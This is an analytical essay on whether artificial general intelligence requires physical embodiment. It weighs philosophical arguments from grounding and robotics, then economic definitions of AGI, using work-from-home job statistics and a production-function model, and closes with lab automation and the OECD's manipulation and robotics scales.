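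Harnad's 2008 prediction that only a machine with grounded words could keep up an unlimited conversation undermines one reason for the Total Turing Test. If he was right, we could tell from conversation alone whether a machine's words were grounded, and watching it fill a kettle would add no evidence on that point. The physical task would help test grounding only if an ungrounded machine might pass the conversation, which Harnad thought unlikely.

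Harnad gives another reason for the larger test, T3, in *Language Writ Large* (2024). He wants to find out how human thinking works by building something that can do everything people do. There are many ways to build a program that only plays chess or only translates, and they may have nothing to do with human thought. Each extra ability in the test rules out some of them. That is a good reason for a scientist who wants to explain people, but a much weaker one for someone who wants a generally capable machine and does not mind if it works quite differently from a person. Harnad also grants that it is reasonable to ask how much sensing and movement T3 should require, given a case like Helen Keller's.

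### Intelligence that develops through action

Brooks came to embodiment through building robots. Many robots of the time made a detailed internal model of a room and planned a path through it before moving. If somebody moved a chair in the meantime, the plan was out of date. Brooks's subsumption architecture connected sensors to movements more directly, through layers of simple behaviours. One layer might steer the robot away from obstacles, while another sent it exploring when nothing was in the way.

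Brooks titled his 1990 paper *Elephants Don't Play Chess* as a criticism of AI researchers who took chess as a model of intelligence, since elephants live complicated lives without it. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he described his group's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as building complete robots that operate in real surroundings, and said this approach had more in common with biological systems than with what people usually called AI.

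Brooks's robots walked rather like insects, and they did support part of his case. According to the survey *Physical AI*, this work shows that closely connecting sensing and movement can produce robust behaviour without a complete internal model of the surroundings, but does not show how a machine could plan far ahead or reason about absent events without some internal record of them. Brooks has not given up the larger idea. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), a technology blogger, reports that Brooks recently republished his 2011 paper on the case for embodied intelligence, which he had written for a conference marking the centenary of Turing's birth.

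A better argument for learning by acting is that it can provide information that watching does not. *Physical AI* gives the example of a drawer that won't open. It may be latched, jammed or badly gripped, and the lack of movement looks the same in each case. A careful extra tug can help tell these causes apart. Likewise, a robot that only holds an arm still may do so perfectly while learning almost nothing about how the arm's parts affect one another when they move.

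A learner benefits from being able to intervene, but it doesn't always need a body to do so. A program can test a guess about causes by changing one line of code and running the code again. People also write down the results of their interventions, so a learner can find out from a repair manual that a certain make of drawer has a hidden latch. The argument for acting in person is most convincing when nobody has recorded the answer or when the answer depends on the particular drawer.

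### A network router with a body

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) extend the argument to language models in *A Call for Embodied AI*. They call embodied AI the necessary next step towards AGI because they think language models learn from a fixed collection of data and cannot keep revising what they know through experience. They want agents that can perceive, act, remember and learn, and see language models as a possible component.

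Paolo and colleagues define embodiment unusually broadly, to include anything that perceives its environment, acts on it, learns from the result and adapts. Their example is a router that learns from the telecommunications traffic it directs and adapts to it. They consider the systems that choose posts on social media closer to embodiment than language models are, because those systems learn from how people respond. They also expect simulators to become the main training grounds. Tan and Jaiswal likewise allow a virtual environment in their definition. So even if Paolo and colleagues are right that AGI must be embodied, a system could meet their condition without being able to handle physical objects.

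The inability to store new memories is a real weakness, as GPT-5's score of zero in that area showed. But adding a robot arm would not fix it, because a robot whose policy never changes would not remember a kitchen it worked in yesterday either. *Physical AI* agrees that attaching a large model to a robot is not enough, since the physical feedback has to keep changing the model. It also describes Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and keeps the skills it acquires in a searchable library, without any retraining of its language model. Voyager learns by acting but has no physical body, which suggests that continued learning may be what is missing.

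Another argument is that every example of intelligence we agree on, human or animal, has a body. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the neuroscientist Bing Brunton infers from this that building embodied systems "may be a necessary path" to intelligence. She presents this as a reasonable hypothesis, which seems about the right strength. All the agreed examples are also made of living cells, need food and descend from common ancestors. Because they share all these features, we can't tell from them which ones intelligence depends on. A machine without a body would be the first informative case.

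### Comparing learners with and without interaction

Paolo and colleagues' main experimental evidence is a 1963 study in which the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein put kittens in pairs on a small carousel. One kitten's movements turned the carousel, while the other could only ride and watch. Both received the same visual input, but only the kitten that moved itself developed normal vision.

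The result supports the view that an animal has to cause some of the changes in what it sees in order to learn to use its eyes properly. But both kittens had bodies, and they differed in whether they controlled their movement. The experiment also measured how the animals used vision to guide their behaviour, so it offers little support for the claim that a system needs a body to learn algebra or contract law.

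Robotics researchers usually study the opposite question, whether general knowledge from the internet improves physical skill. *Physical AI* describes π0.5, a system trained on both robot movements and web material that does household tasks in homes that were not in its training data. Another project, Open X-Embodiment, found that training on data from several kinds of robot can improve performance. Both projects measure success by what a robot manages to do, so high scores are little evidence of whether robot data would make a model better at following a legal argument.

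A direct test would take two copies of the same model and train one further on a large amount of robot data, including what the robot sensed, how it moved and what happened next. The other would train on the same amount of additional text and video. Engineers would then compare the two on mathematics, law and other subjects that need no movement. A third copy could practise by writing and running programs, to separate the effect of interaction from the effect of a physical body. Neither Paolo and colleagues nor Tan and Jaiswal report such a comparison.

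Even if the robot copy clearly outperformed the text copy, that would show only that physical experience helps. Showing that it is necessary would require the text copy to stop improving short of human ability, however much more it read. For now, the claim that general intelligence cannot develop without a body rests on an analogy with animals and on theories of learning.

### Skilled action as the core of intelligence

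The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and a large group of colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test" in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022). In this test, an artificial model of an animal has to deal with the world as skilfully as the living animal does. An artificial mouse, for instance, might have to climb, forage and escape as well as a real one. They want to move attention from language and games to abilities that all animals share, inherited through more than 500 million years of evolution.

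The embodied Turing test measures physical skill, but it is not a test for AGI. A perfect artificial mouse would pass it without being able to read. The test's proponents also expect work on artificial animals to provide a roadmap for the next generation of AI. Someone could accept that roadmap and still choose a different test for AGI.

Physical skill is a doubtful candidate for the core of human general intelligence, because people mostly don't stand out from other animals in it. In *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) count embodiment among the problems that language models must solve to reach human-level intelligence, but they also note that human senses and movement are not generally better than those of other higher animals, including other primates. Researchers largely attribute the human advantage in thinking to language. Movement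 could still be necessary for intelligence without being what sets people apart.

Tan and Jaiswal want a physical test for a different reason. They predict that most discerning AI researchers will not be fully convinced that a system is AGI until it has controlled a robot successfully for a long time in live, uncontrolled situations. Their example is a child, who may know little law or physics but copes with ordinary life without anyone having to restart or redesign her. They concede that many individual abilities need no body.

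They also anticipate the objection that navigation and motor control belong to robotics and not to AGI. They reply that the same reasoning would justify removing vision and language too, leaving only abstract planning. This is a fair challenge to Hendrycks and colleagues, who keep tests of sight and hearing but drop touch and movement.

Still, a task can convincingly demonstrate intelligence without being a component of it. A chemistry teacher might check whether a pupil understands a procedure by watching her carry it out, but accept a clear explanation from a pupil with a broken arm. A company hiring a laboratory technician needs someone to do the work, so it cannot accept an explanation instead. Tan and Jaiswal mostly treat physical tasks as the teacher does, as evidence of intelligence. If long experience showed that some written or simulated test was equally hard to fool, their argument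 would give no reason to prefer a physical one.

### Physical AGI as a separate goal

The survey *Physical AI* sets the goal of physical artificial general intelligence, or Physical AGI, which it defines as a system that combines broad understanding, learning and reasoning with reliable action in the physical world. The system must solve unfamiliar real-world problems in many domains about as well as capable people do. The survey describes such a system by four qualities, taking breadth and depth from Morris and colleagues' distinction between generality and performance and adding two that concern learning. A robot that makes coffee could show each quality in a different way.

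| Quality | What it means | What a coffee-making robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | The range of physical conditions in which the system works | Use kettles, drip pots and capsule machines in differently arranged kitchens |
| Depth | How accurately and reliably it works there | Notice that a cup is slipping and tighten its grip before it spills |
| Plasticity | How cheaply it learns when its existing skills fail | Master an unfamiliar coffee grinder in three attempts, not three thousand |
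| Continuity | Whether what it learns lasts | Work the same grinder a month later and still know how to use a kettle |

These qualities address a weakness in Wozniak's coffee test, which a company might pass by training one robot in thousands of homes. Under the Physical AGI definition, that robot would have demonstrated breadth in making coffee but not plasticity. The survey treats a large but fixed set of skills as weak evidence of adaptability. It does not measure breadth by counting tasks, because many tasks with different names use the same grip, while a small change in friction can make one task much harder. People may help the robot learn, but their demonstrations and corrections count toward the resources it needed to learn.

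The survey describes active physical exploration as necessary for reaching Physical AGI and acknowledges that no system has yet demonstrated the required capabilities. A machine would unsurprisingly need practice with physical objects to become good at handling unfamiliar ones, but this does not show that AGI in general requires such practice. Physical AGI is one specific goal, and its definition gives no reason to exclude from AGI a system that reasons as well as people about everything but cannot lift a cup.

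### What exam results can count against

Systems without bodies already do well in subjects that seem to demand understanding. Tan and Jaiswal acknowledged in 2023 that GPT-4 had done very well in the main American bar exam and the law school entry test. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, and newer models have come out since, so current systems can probably do at least as well. Such models may also help with reasoning about physical work. According to *Physical AI*, early evaluations of GPT-6 Astra explored whether a general-purpose model could plan a robot's task, work out why it failed and plan again. The survey does not regard such models as an established substitute for reliable control of the robot's movements.

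Results like these are evidence against the claim that a system must act in the physical world to become good at law or mathematics. Paolo and colleagues could still be right about abilities where models are weak, as GPT-5 was at forming lasting memories. If models without robots learn to do that too, few weaknesses will remain that the lack of a body could explain.

The evidence against Harnad is harder to interpret. His 2008 prediction was about machines with language alone, and GPT-5 can also process pictures and sound. He also meant everything a person can say, over any length of conversation, and might consider a mathematics exam only a fragment of that. Still, these systems can do a lot without hands, which makes it less likely that the rest of human conversation requires them. Harnad could answer that the models pass exams without meaning anything, as the man in the Chinese Room answers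 letters he cannot read. If so, no exam result could refute his theory of meaning. But the theory would also have no bearing on AGI for those who define AGI by what a system can do, because a machine whose words meant nothing to it could do everything they require.

None of this affects the claim that skilled action is part of intelligence. A perfect score in mathematics is not evidence that a system can fill a kettle, and people who count physical skill as part of intelligence do not claim that mathematics requires it. They and their critics disagree about whether filling a kettle uses intelligence or some other ability that people also have.

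## The economic case: how much human work is physical

The economic case for counting physical ability rests on the work people are paid to do, whether or not a task like filling a kettle takes intelligence. Hotels and hospitals pay people to fill kettles, lift, clean, cook, repair machines and wash patients. If AGI means a machine that can do the work people do, and much of that work is physical, then a system without a body is not AGI, however well it reasons.

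Several people and companies have defined AGI, or something close to it, in terms of work, but they disagree about whether physical work counts. Economists have estimated how many jobs must be done in person, though they did so to study the COVID-19 pandemic, not AI.

### Definitions that refer to work

In 2005 the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", a proposal that Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes at length. Nilsson wanted AI programs to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and would have measured progress by the fraction they could do acceptably. He expected colleagues to complain that nobody could ever automate all of those jobs, and answered by asking what else human-level AI could mean, since humans do all of them.

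Nilsson illustrated the test with a sample of 22 jobs from an American list. Nine are mainly manual or involve patrolling a place: housekeeping cleaner, roofer's helper, farm worker, dishwasher, home health aide, small engine repairer, machine assembler, security guard and hand packer. Eight, including programmer, paralegal, proofreader and financial examiner, consist mostly of work that can be done at a computer. The other five, such as receptionist, tour guide and shop assistant, take little dexterity but usually require someone to be there. By this rough sorting, a system that did all computer work perfectly would pass in 8 of the 22 jobs, or 36%.

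Nilsson meant the employment test to measure intelligence and not only usefulness. His lecture slides list it beside the Turing test under the question of how we would know that a computational system was intelligent. But specialised machines, such as one that loads restaurant dishwashers, could raise the fraction of jobs that machines can do without any of them becoming more general. The AGI roadmap group saw the same weakness in long lists of tasks.

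The economist Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes a milder claim from Nilsson, that real human-level AI would mean machines could automate most of the tasks people do for pay, rather than all jobs. If Nilsson is right, a machine that could not do most paid tasks would fall short of human level, but one that could would not necessarily be intelligent in every way that people are.

The best-known economic definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" but does not say whether physical work such as roofing counts. Morris and colleagues doubt that it does because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, but that is weak evidence of what the company meant in 2018, when it still had robotics researchers. An early OpenAI statement of technical goals included getting a robot bought from another manufacturer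 to do basic housework. The company also wrote that it chose such projects partly to develop general learning algorithms, so it might have valued housework mainly as a source of hard problems. The evidence does not strongly support either reading, though the plain meaning of "economically valuable work" includes roofing.

OpenAI's executives have since described AGI in ways that exclude physical work such as roofing. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, expected AI that could do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer, which is close to the remote-worker standard of the Turing-AGI Test. In September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) reports that when someone asked whether the company was formally declaring that it had achieved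 AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

The answer once had financial consequences. According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. In April 2026 the two companies amended their deal so that OpenAI's payments no longer depended on its technical progress. The charter's definition still stands, but OpenAI did not show at the launch how Astra met it. It also left out Astra's results on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles Sam Altman published that April put less weight on AGI than the charter had.

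A profit threshold is an economic definition that ignores physical ability, because a software company could reach it without doing any physical work. The same is true of the "Modern Turing Test", which Morris and colleagues describe and which DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed. In this test, an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. A system could pass by trading or selling software, which would show that it can make money but not that it can do most kinds of work.

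Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the problem by separating AGI from "Replacement AI", their term for AI that could run an economy, and they state that their AGI Score does not directly predict automation. Brynjolfsson, who quoted Nilsson's claim about paid tasks, co-wrote the paper, so at least one economist who studies automation was willing to separate the two ideas.

| Definition | What the system must do | Does physical work count? |
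|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Do people's jobs acceptably, scored by the fraction of jobs | Yes |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Not stated |
| OpenAI's reported 2023 contract | Be able to generate $100 billion in profit | Only if it brings in profit |
| Suleyman's Modern Turing Test | Turn $100,000 into $1 million | Not needed |
| Remote-worker standard | Do a skilled remote worker's tasks | No |
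| Replacement AI | Take over the work of an economy | Yes |

If the charter's definition covers all paid work, whether a system without a body could satisfy it depends on what "most" means and how much of that work is physical.

### Counting the jobs that need someone on the spot

When governments closed workplaces in 2020, Dingel and Neiman (2020) estimated in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home. Those jobs pay more on average and account for 46% of wages. The other 63% of jobs, which account for 54% of wages, need someone to be there for at least some of the work.

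The two economists used O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that uses surveys to describe almost a thousand occupations. They ruled out any occupation that met at least one of fifteen conditions. Several conditions apply when handling objects, operating vehicles or repairing equipment is very important to the job. Others apply when people work outdoors every day, get minor burns or cuts every week, or spend most of their time walking. The economists also ruled out occupations in which the average person used email less than once a month. Then they matched the results to the government's 2018 figures for employment and wages.

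A job can fail the work-from-home test without being manual. Working directly with the public disqualified occupations with 22% of jobs, and it was the only reason for ruling out occupations with 8.6% of jobs and 6.3% of wages. The test classed travel agents and telephone operators as unable to work from home, although many of them mostly talk and type. Only 9% of jobs were in occupations where handling and moving objects was rated at least very important. Neither this figure nor the 63% of jobs that fail the test measures how much work needs skilled hands. The 63% includes jobs that need only someone's presence, and the 9% leaves out jobs in which people often handle things but rate it as less than very important.

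The list of conditions also made mistakes in the other direction, classing couriers, photographers, childcare workers and 98% of teachers as able to work from home. Remote lessons were common at the time, but teaching five-year-olds involves a good deal that can't be done through a screen. Dingel and Neiman calculated that treating teachers as unable to work from home would lower the remote share by about six percentage points, to roughly 31%. As a check, each of them also rated the occupations by judgement. Their ratings agreed about 85% of the time and put slightly fewer jobs in the remote group than the list did.

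They regarded 37% as an upper limit, since they counted only features that clearly prevent working from home and ignored many that merely make it difficult. They cite two surveys from the pandemic that give the figure some support. In one, 35% of American respondents worked entirely from home in May 2020, and in the other, British firms reported that 37% of employees were working from home that spring. People worked from home far less before the pandemic. The American Time Use Survey for 2018 found that under a quarter of full-time workers did any work at home on an average day, and that these workers spent well under half their working hours there. So people did less than about an eighth of full-time work at home, though many could have done more if their employers had allowed it.

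### How the answer changes with the unit

A machine that did every remote job better than any person, and could do nothing else, would outperform humans at 37% of jobs, well short of half. Measured by wages, the share is 46%, close enough to half that a small change in method could change whether the machine outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

One such change is to drop the condition about working with the public, on the grounds that a machine with a voice and a face on a screen could serve customers. The remote share then rises to about 46% of jobs and 52% of wages, so the same machine would now pass when measured by wages but still fail when measured by jobs. The result would depend on whether customers accept a screen, which isn't a measure of the system's intelligence or physical ability.

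| What is counted | Remote share |
|---|---|
| US jobs | 37% |
| US jobs, with teachers counted as on the spot | About 31% |
| US wages | 46% |
| US jobs, without the public-contact condition | About 46% |
| US wages, without the public-contact condition | About 52% |
| Jobs in the San Jose area | 51% |
| Wages in the San Jose area | 66% |
| Jobs in Mexico or Turkey | Under 25% |

Dingel and Neiman assumed that people in every occupation work the same number of hours when they estimated that remote jobs account for 46% of pay. If lawyers and programmers work longer weeks than part-time waiters, remote jobs make up a larger share of both hours and pay than these figures show, which would bring their share of pay closer to half, or perhaps above it.

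In principle, counting tasks instead of whole jobs also raises the share of work that a system without a body could do. A nurse cannot work from home, but she writes notes and checks prescriptions, and such a system might do some of that. The increase may be small, though. Dingel and Neiman cite a review by the economists Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais, who reported that the median worker thought only 6% of their job could feasibly be done at home. Workers may underestimate this share if nobody has ever reorganised their jobs around working from home, and the survey predates the pandemic.

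The share also varies widely from place to place. In the San Jose area of California, where many technology companies are based, people could do 51% of jobs from home, and those jobs account for 66% of wages. In the Fort Myers area of Florida, the figures are 28% of jobs and 34% of wages. People in the two places who judge by the work around them could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about whether most economically valuable work happens on a computer.

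The share of jobs that can be done from home is even smaller in poorer countries. Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to 85 other countries and found that the share may be only half as large in those with an income per person below a third of the American level. Over 40% of jobs in Sweden and the United Kingdom could be done from home, compared with under 25% in Mexico and Turkey. These estimates assume that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere, which probably makes them too high for poor countries. The economist Fernando Saltiel used surveys of workers in ten developing economies and found shares ranging from 5% to 23%. His estimates were roughly 5% for Ghana and 9% for Laos, compared with 14% and 21% under the American classification.

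Most of the world's workers live outside the rich countries, so a worldwide count of jobs would make the physical share larger than the American 63%. Weighting jobs by wages would reduce the difference, since rich countries pay more. A definition that refers only to "humans" does not specify which measure to use, and it is hard to see how the nature of intelligence would favor either.

Wages also leave out unpaid work. Parents cook, clean and look after children, all of which a restaurant, a cleaner or a nursery would charge for. If "economically valuable" includes this work, the physical share goes up. OpenAI's planned housework robot would have done mostly this kind of work, and very little of its output would have appeared in the national accounts.

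### Unlimited remote work and the physical work that remains

The charter treats AGI as important because of its likely effect on the economy, and an economy's output is not just the sum of what separate jobs produce. Dingel and Neiman warned that remote and on-site jobs probably depend on each other. For example, a restaurant that is short of cooks can't serve more dinners by adding bookkeepers and menu designers.

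To see how large this effect could be, suppose a firm installs boilers, and each installation takes 46 minutes of paperwork and planning and 54 minutes in the customer's house. If software cuts the paperwork and planning to nothing, each job still takes 54 minutes, so the firm can do about 1.85 jobs (100/54) in the time it used to need for one. Improving the software further will not raise that number, because the paperwork and planning already take no time.

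Economists describe the same relationship for a whole economy with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of work into output. Let R be the amount of remote work and P the amount of physical work, both equal to 1 today, and use wages as a rough guide to how much each contributes:

Output = 1 / (0.46/R + 0.54/P)

When R and P are both 1, output is 1. If P stays at 1 and remote work grows without limit, 0.46/R shrinks toward zero and output rises toward 1/0.54, or about 1.85. Unlimited free remote work would therefore not quite double output. A country whose output grows by 2% a year reaches the same level in about 31 years.

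This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which measures how easily firms can replace one kind of work with the other when relative prices change. At 0.5, if remote work becomes 10% cheaper relative to physical work, firms increase the ratio of remote to physical work by only about 5%. At zero, firms need the two in fixed proportions, as a taxi company needs one driver for each car. At values above 1, enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

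The elasticity e matters more than the 46% because it determines whether output has a ceiling. The ceiling is (1/0.54)^(e/(1 − e)) if e is below 1, and there is none if e is 1 or higher.

| Elasticity | Output if remote work increases tenfold | Output if remote work is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.71 | 1.85 |
| 0.75 | 2.34 | 6.35 |
| 0.9 | 2.68 | 256 |
| 1 | 2.88 | No limit |

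With an elasticity of 0.25, physical work keeps the economy close to its original size. With 0.9, output could grow 256-fold, but only with far more than a tenfold increase in remote work. The 0.5 in this example is an assumption. Even a good measurement would come from an economy where remote work had become somewhat cheaper, so it would be a poor guide to one where remote work cost almost nothing.

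The elasticity is probably higher over decades than over months. If advice became free tomorrow, a shop would still need staff. Over ten years, customers could switch to ordering through a system that identifies exactly what fits them, and shops would need fewer staff. Warehouse workers and drivers would still have to get the goods to customers, so the change would reduce physical work without eliminating it. Some physical work may be even harder to replace, such as turning a patient in bed.

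The formula holds P at 1, but if software did all the remote work, the 37% of workers who used to do it could take other jobs. If they all moved into physical work and did it as well as the people already there, P would rise by a factor of 100/63, or about 1.6, and the ceiling would rise from 1.85 to about 2.9. The true figure would be lower, because the new workers would be less productive than experienced ones for some time. Capable robots would have a larger effect, because they could keep adding to P after all the displaced workers had moved.

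The charter's definition also depends on which prices are used to value work. With an elasticity below 1, a kind of work makes up a smaller share of the economy's value as it becomes abundant. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, remote work accounts for 46% of the value of output today, about 8% after a tenfold increase and almost nothing when it is unlimited, at which point physical workers earn about 3.4 times their present pay. So if "economically valuable work" is measured at current prices, a system that took over all remote work would reduce its own share of valuable work by making remote work abundant. The sensible remedy is to weight work by the wages people earned before the system arrived, but the charter specifies no date.

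### Science that waits on hands

Laboratory research depends heavily on physical work, even though it looks like pure thinking. Dingel and Neiman estimate that 54% of jobs in the life, physical and social sciences could be done from home based on the O*NET surveys, but only 36% based on their own judgement. The gap is understandable, since a chemist may spend one week writing and the next at a lab bench.

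Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* (2026) describes Grace Chahyadinata, a graduate student in neuroscience at Harvard, who implants a tiny lens in a mouse's brain to study how it represents hunger or heart rate. She anaesthetises the animal, grips its skull between two metal bars and hooks its front teeth over a third. If the position is wrong by a few millimetres, the experiment fails. Beginners can take half an hour to get the head into the frame, and if the first dose of anaesthetic wears off, they have to start again. Chahyadinata has performed the surgery hundreds of times and still has trouble explaining to an undergraduate how to find the right spot, because every mouse's skull is slightly different.

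An AI system that reads the literature in an afternoon would save her time, but it would not put the mouse in the frame. Suppose a project takes a hundred days, thirty for reading, planning and analysis and seventy at the bench. If AI did the first thirty days' work instantly, the project would take seventy days, and she could finish about 1.4 projects in the time she now needs for one.

This estimate may be too low, because better thinking can also reduce the amount of bench work. If a system predicted which experiments would fail, and she could skip half of them, the project would take thirty-five days and she could finish nearly three projects in the original time. Thinking would then replace some physical work, so the elasticity would be higher. How much bench work this could save depends on the science. A program that predicts a protein's shape can save months of lab work, but someone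 still has to test whether a drug predicted to bind to that protein helps a living animal.

Laboratories were automating physical work long before language models existed. A machine introduced in 1957 ran sixty blood tests an hour, and by the 1990s drug companies were screening hundreds of thousands of compounds a day. These machines repeat a fixed sequence under controlled conditions, so a stuck cap or a misplaced tube can stop them. According to Nautilus, scientists use an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of instrument, and manufacturers have automated only a few hundred. Cost is one reason. An automated centrifuge, which spins samples to separate their parts, sells for about $80,000, compared with $2,000 for an ordinary one.

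The company Medra AI wants general-purpose robots to use the cheap lab instruments that people already use. Its founder, Michelle Lee, argues that however much one thinks about science, someone eventually has to do the experiments. Her plans depend on how quickly robots become reliable and dexterous. The roboticist Ken Goldberg told Nautilus that researchers were "not even close" to understanding how to replicate human dexterity. When the magazine asked Lee about his doubts, she conceded that full human dexterity was five to ten years away. Both accept that hands-on lab work limits research, and they disagree mainly about how soon machines can take it over.

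The case is evidence against the claim that a system without a body could do all of a scientist's job. It is weaker evidence about economic definitions that require only "most" work, and it applies to some sciences more than others. Mathematicians don't need a lab, and astronomers may spend years on data that a telescope has already collected.

### Objections to defining AGI by work

Many researchers would reply that economic value is the wrong measure of intelligence. Morris and colleagues grant that the charter's definition usefully concerns what a system can do instead of how it does it, and that money offers a way to measure this. But they point out that some things associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional understanding, may have no clear price. They also object that the definition seems to require a system to be deployed before it counts as AGI, when laws,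 ethics or public distrust might prevent a capable system from ever earning anything.

AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* makes a related objection. People care about AGI because they expect it to have large effects, but a definition has to refer to properties of the system itself, which are only weakly linked to those effects. Businesses need years to reorganise around a new tool, so anyone who defines AGI by its economic effects may be able to recognise it only in retrospect.

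Morris and colleagues solve this by asking what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work. Nilsson's test already works this way, since he asked whether machines could do a job acceptably, not whether an employer had hired them. A robot that could repair roofs would still pass even if no insurer would cover it, so the objection about deployment does not remove physical work from the definition.

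The objection about value is stronger. Machines have outperformed people at physical work for two centuries without anyone calling them intelligent. A combine harvester does the work of a large team of farm labourers, and a power loom outperforms any weaver. Wages also depend on how many people can do a job, so difficult work that many people are good at, such as looking after small children, can be poorly paid. If the price of work does not track the intelligence it takes, then the 54% of American wages that go to people who have to be there in person is weak evidence of how much of human intelligence is physical.

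Nilsson's reply still has some force, because he was not arguing from wages. He argued that the same species does all of these jobs, and that one person can often learn several of them. A farm worker can take a shift in the hotel kitchen when the harvest is over, but a harvesting machine cannot. On this view, the wider the range of jobs within one system's reach, the stronger its claim to general intelligence, and a person who can learn both paralegal work and engine repair has a wider range than a system limited to paralegal work. That reasoning supports including physical work in the test, but the labour statistics add little to it, since it would hold even if physical work accounted for only a tenth of wages.

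Another reply is that AI without a body can direct human hands. If a householder pointed a phone at a broken boiler, the system could identify the fault and tell him which valve to turn. He would do the physical work himself, using knowledge he once had to pay a plumber for. In the formula, this guidance makes physical work more productive. If it raised P by 20%, the ceiling with an elasticity of 0.5 would rise from 1.85 to about 2.2.

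Having a person carry out a machine's instructions helps most when the hard part of a job is knowing what to do. It helps less when the hard part is doing it, as Chahyadinata found when she tried to explain her surgery to an undergraduate. It also fits poorly with the charter, which requires "highly autonomous" systems. A machine that needs a person to turn every valve does not outperform a plumber on its own, even if the two together might.

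The arrangement could make economic sense for a long time, though. The Foresight Institute appeals to comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo formulated for trade between countries. Two parties can both gain from trading even if one is better at everything, as long as their relative strengths differ. A system that was slightly better than people at plumbing but a thousand times better at law would do best to practice law and leave the plumbing to people. So machines could meet the charter's standard by outperforming humans at most work, yet not count as Replacement AI because they had not replaced people. Comparative advantage does not guarantee that people would earn enough to live on. The economist Robin Hanson, whom the Foresight Institute quotes, has described a future in which machines do almost all jobs for less than it costs to keep a person alive.

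The remaining reply is that AI may speed up robotics. A system that can do any remote job can do the remote part of a robotics engineer's job, which includes designing grippers, writing control software and analysing failed trials. If it did these things well enough, it would lead to machines that could do the physical work too, and a definition that left it out until then would apply too late. This is a good reason for governments and investors to pay attention to such a system. But being able to help build a machine that repairs roofs is different from being able to repair them, so the reply is a poor reason for saying that the system already meets the charter's definition.

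The speed-up also depends on physical work. Engineers have to build a gripper to find out whether it can hold a wet glass, and they have to break many glasses while testing it. Simulation may remove some of those trials, just as better predictions may remove some of Chahyadinata's experiments. The rest will take place on workbenches and, for now, will need a person to clean up afterward.

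## The case for scoring physical ability separately

Suppose a system can design a gripper and analyse every failed trial, but a person still has to sweep up the glasses broken during testing. Some definitions would count the system as AGI and others would not, but a hospital considering buying it would learn little from either verdict. A middle position is to test mental and physical ability separately and publish both results. Some supporters of this approach would still award the AGI label for the mental results alone, while others would stop using the label.

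### Two results instead of one

Morris and colleagues come close to the version that keeps the label, since they treat physical skill as an optional addition to generality. They also want a model's documentation to report how its performance varies across tasks, and that report could include a column for physical tasks. They compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so an examiner would compare a robot's cooking with that of people who can cook. The same system might then rate as Expert in mental work and Emerging in cooking. Hendrycks and colleagues advise publishing a profile beside the total, which also supports separate scores.

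In 2022, just after Musk predicted AGI by 2029, Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet against it in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of five tasks in 2029, so he could win without the physical one, cooking. Marcus ordered the tasks from the easiest for most people, understanding a film, to those that demand expertise, and put cooking third, ahead of programming and mathematical proofs. Within a week, other backers had raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk had not replied.

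Four of the ten ways to choose three of Marcus's five tasks leave out cooking. Marcus reasoned that one or two successes could not establish the "general" part of artificial general intelligence. On that view, generality comes from having enough different abilities, and no single ability, including cooking, is indispensable.

In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do all three tasks. Anyone who scores physical ability separately needs a similar rule. Otherwise a company could publish a chatbot's reasoning score next to a robot arm's gripping score, and readers might think one machine has both abilities.

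### The OECD's scales for manipulation and robotics

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has built separate scales of this kind. Its AI Capability Indicators cover nine abilities, including language, creativity, vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence, with five levels for each. A system at level 5 matches every aspect of the human ability. The OECD says 32 experts wrote the technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them. It released the indicators as a trial version for researchers and policymakers to criticise.

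Manipulation means handling objects, which involves touch and planning as well as movement. Robotic intelligence means pursuing goals independently in natural surroundings. Its scale reflects how complicated the task and surroundings are, how vague the instructions are, how much uncertainty the robot faces, and what social and ethical judgement it needs. The OECD gives typical tasks for each level.

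| Level | Manipulation | Robotic intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move cereal boxes from fixed positions into cases | Vacuum a floor |
| 2 | Pick up toy blocks and put them in a container | Pick fruit |
| 3 | Set a table for a meal | Transport supplies and clean in a hospital |
| 4 | Unload a dishwasher | Cook with whatever ingredients are available |
| 5 | Help a person get dressed | Assist a disabled person at home |

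A system must reliably show most of the abilities in a level's description to earn that level. The OECD experts placed manipulation and robotic intelligence at level 2 as of November 2024. Their typical examples were a robot arm in a tightly controlled factory and an autonomous delivery robot. Wozniak's coffee test would probably need about level 4 on both scales, because the robot must handle unfamiliar equipment in a cluttered kitchen and plan around whatever is missing.

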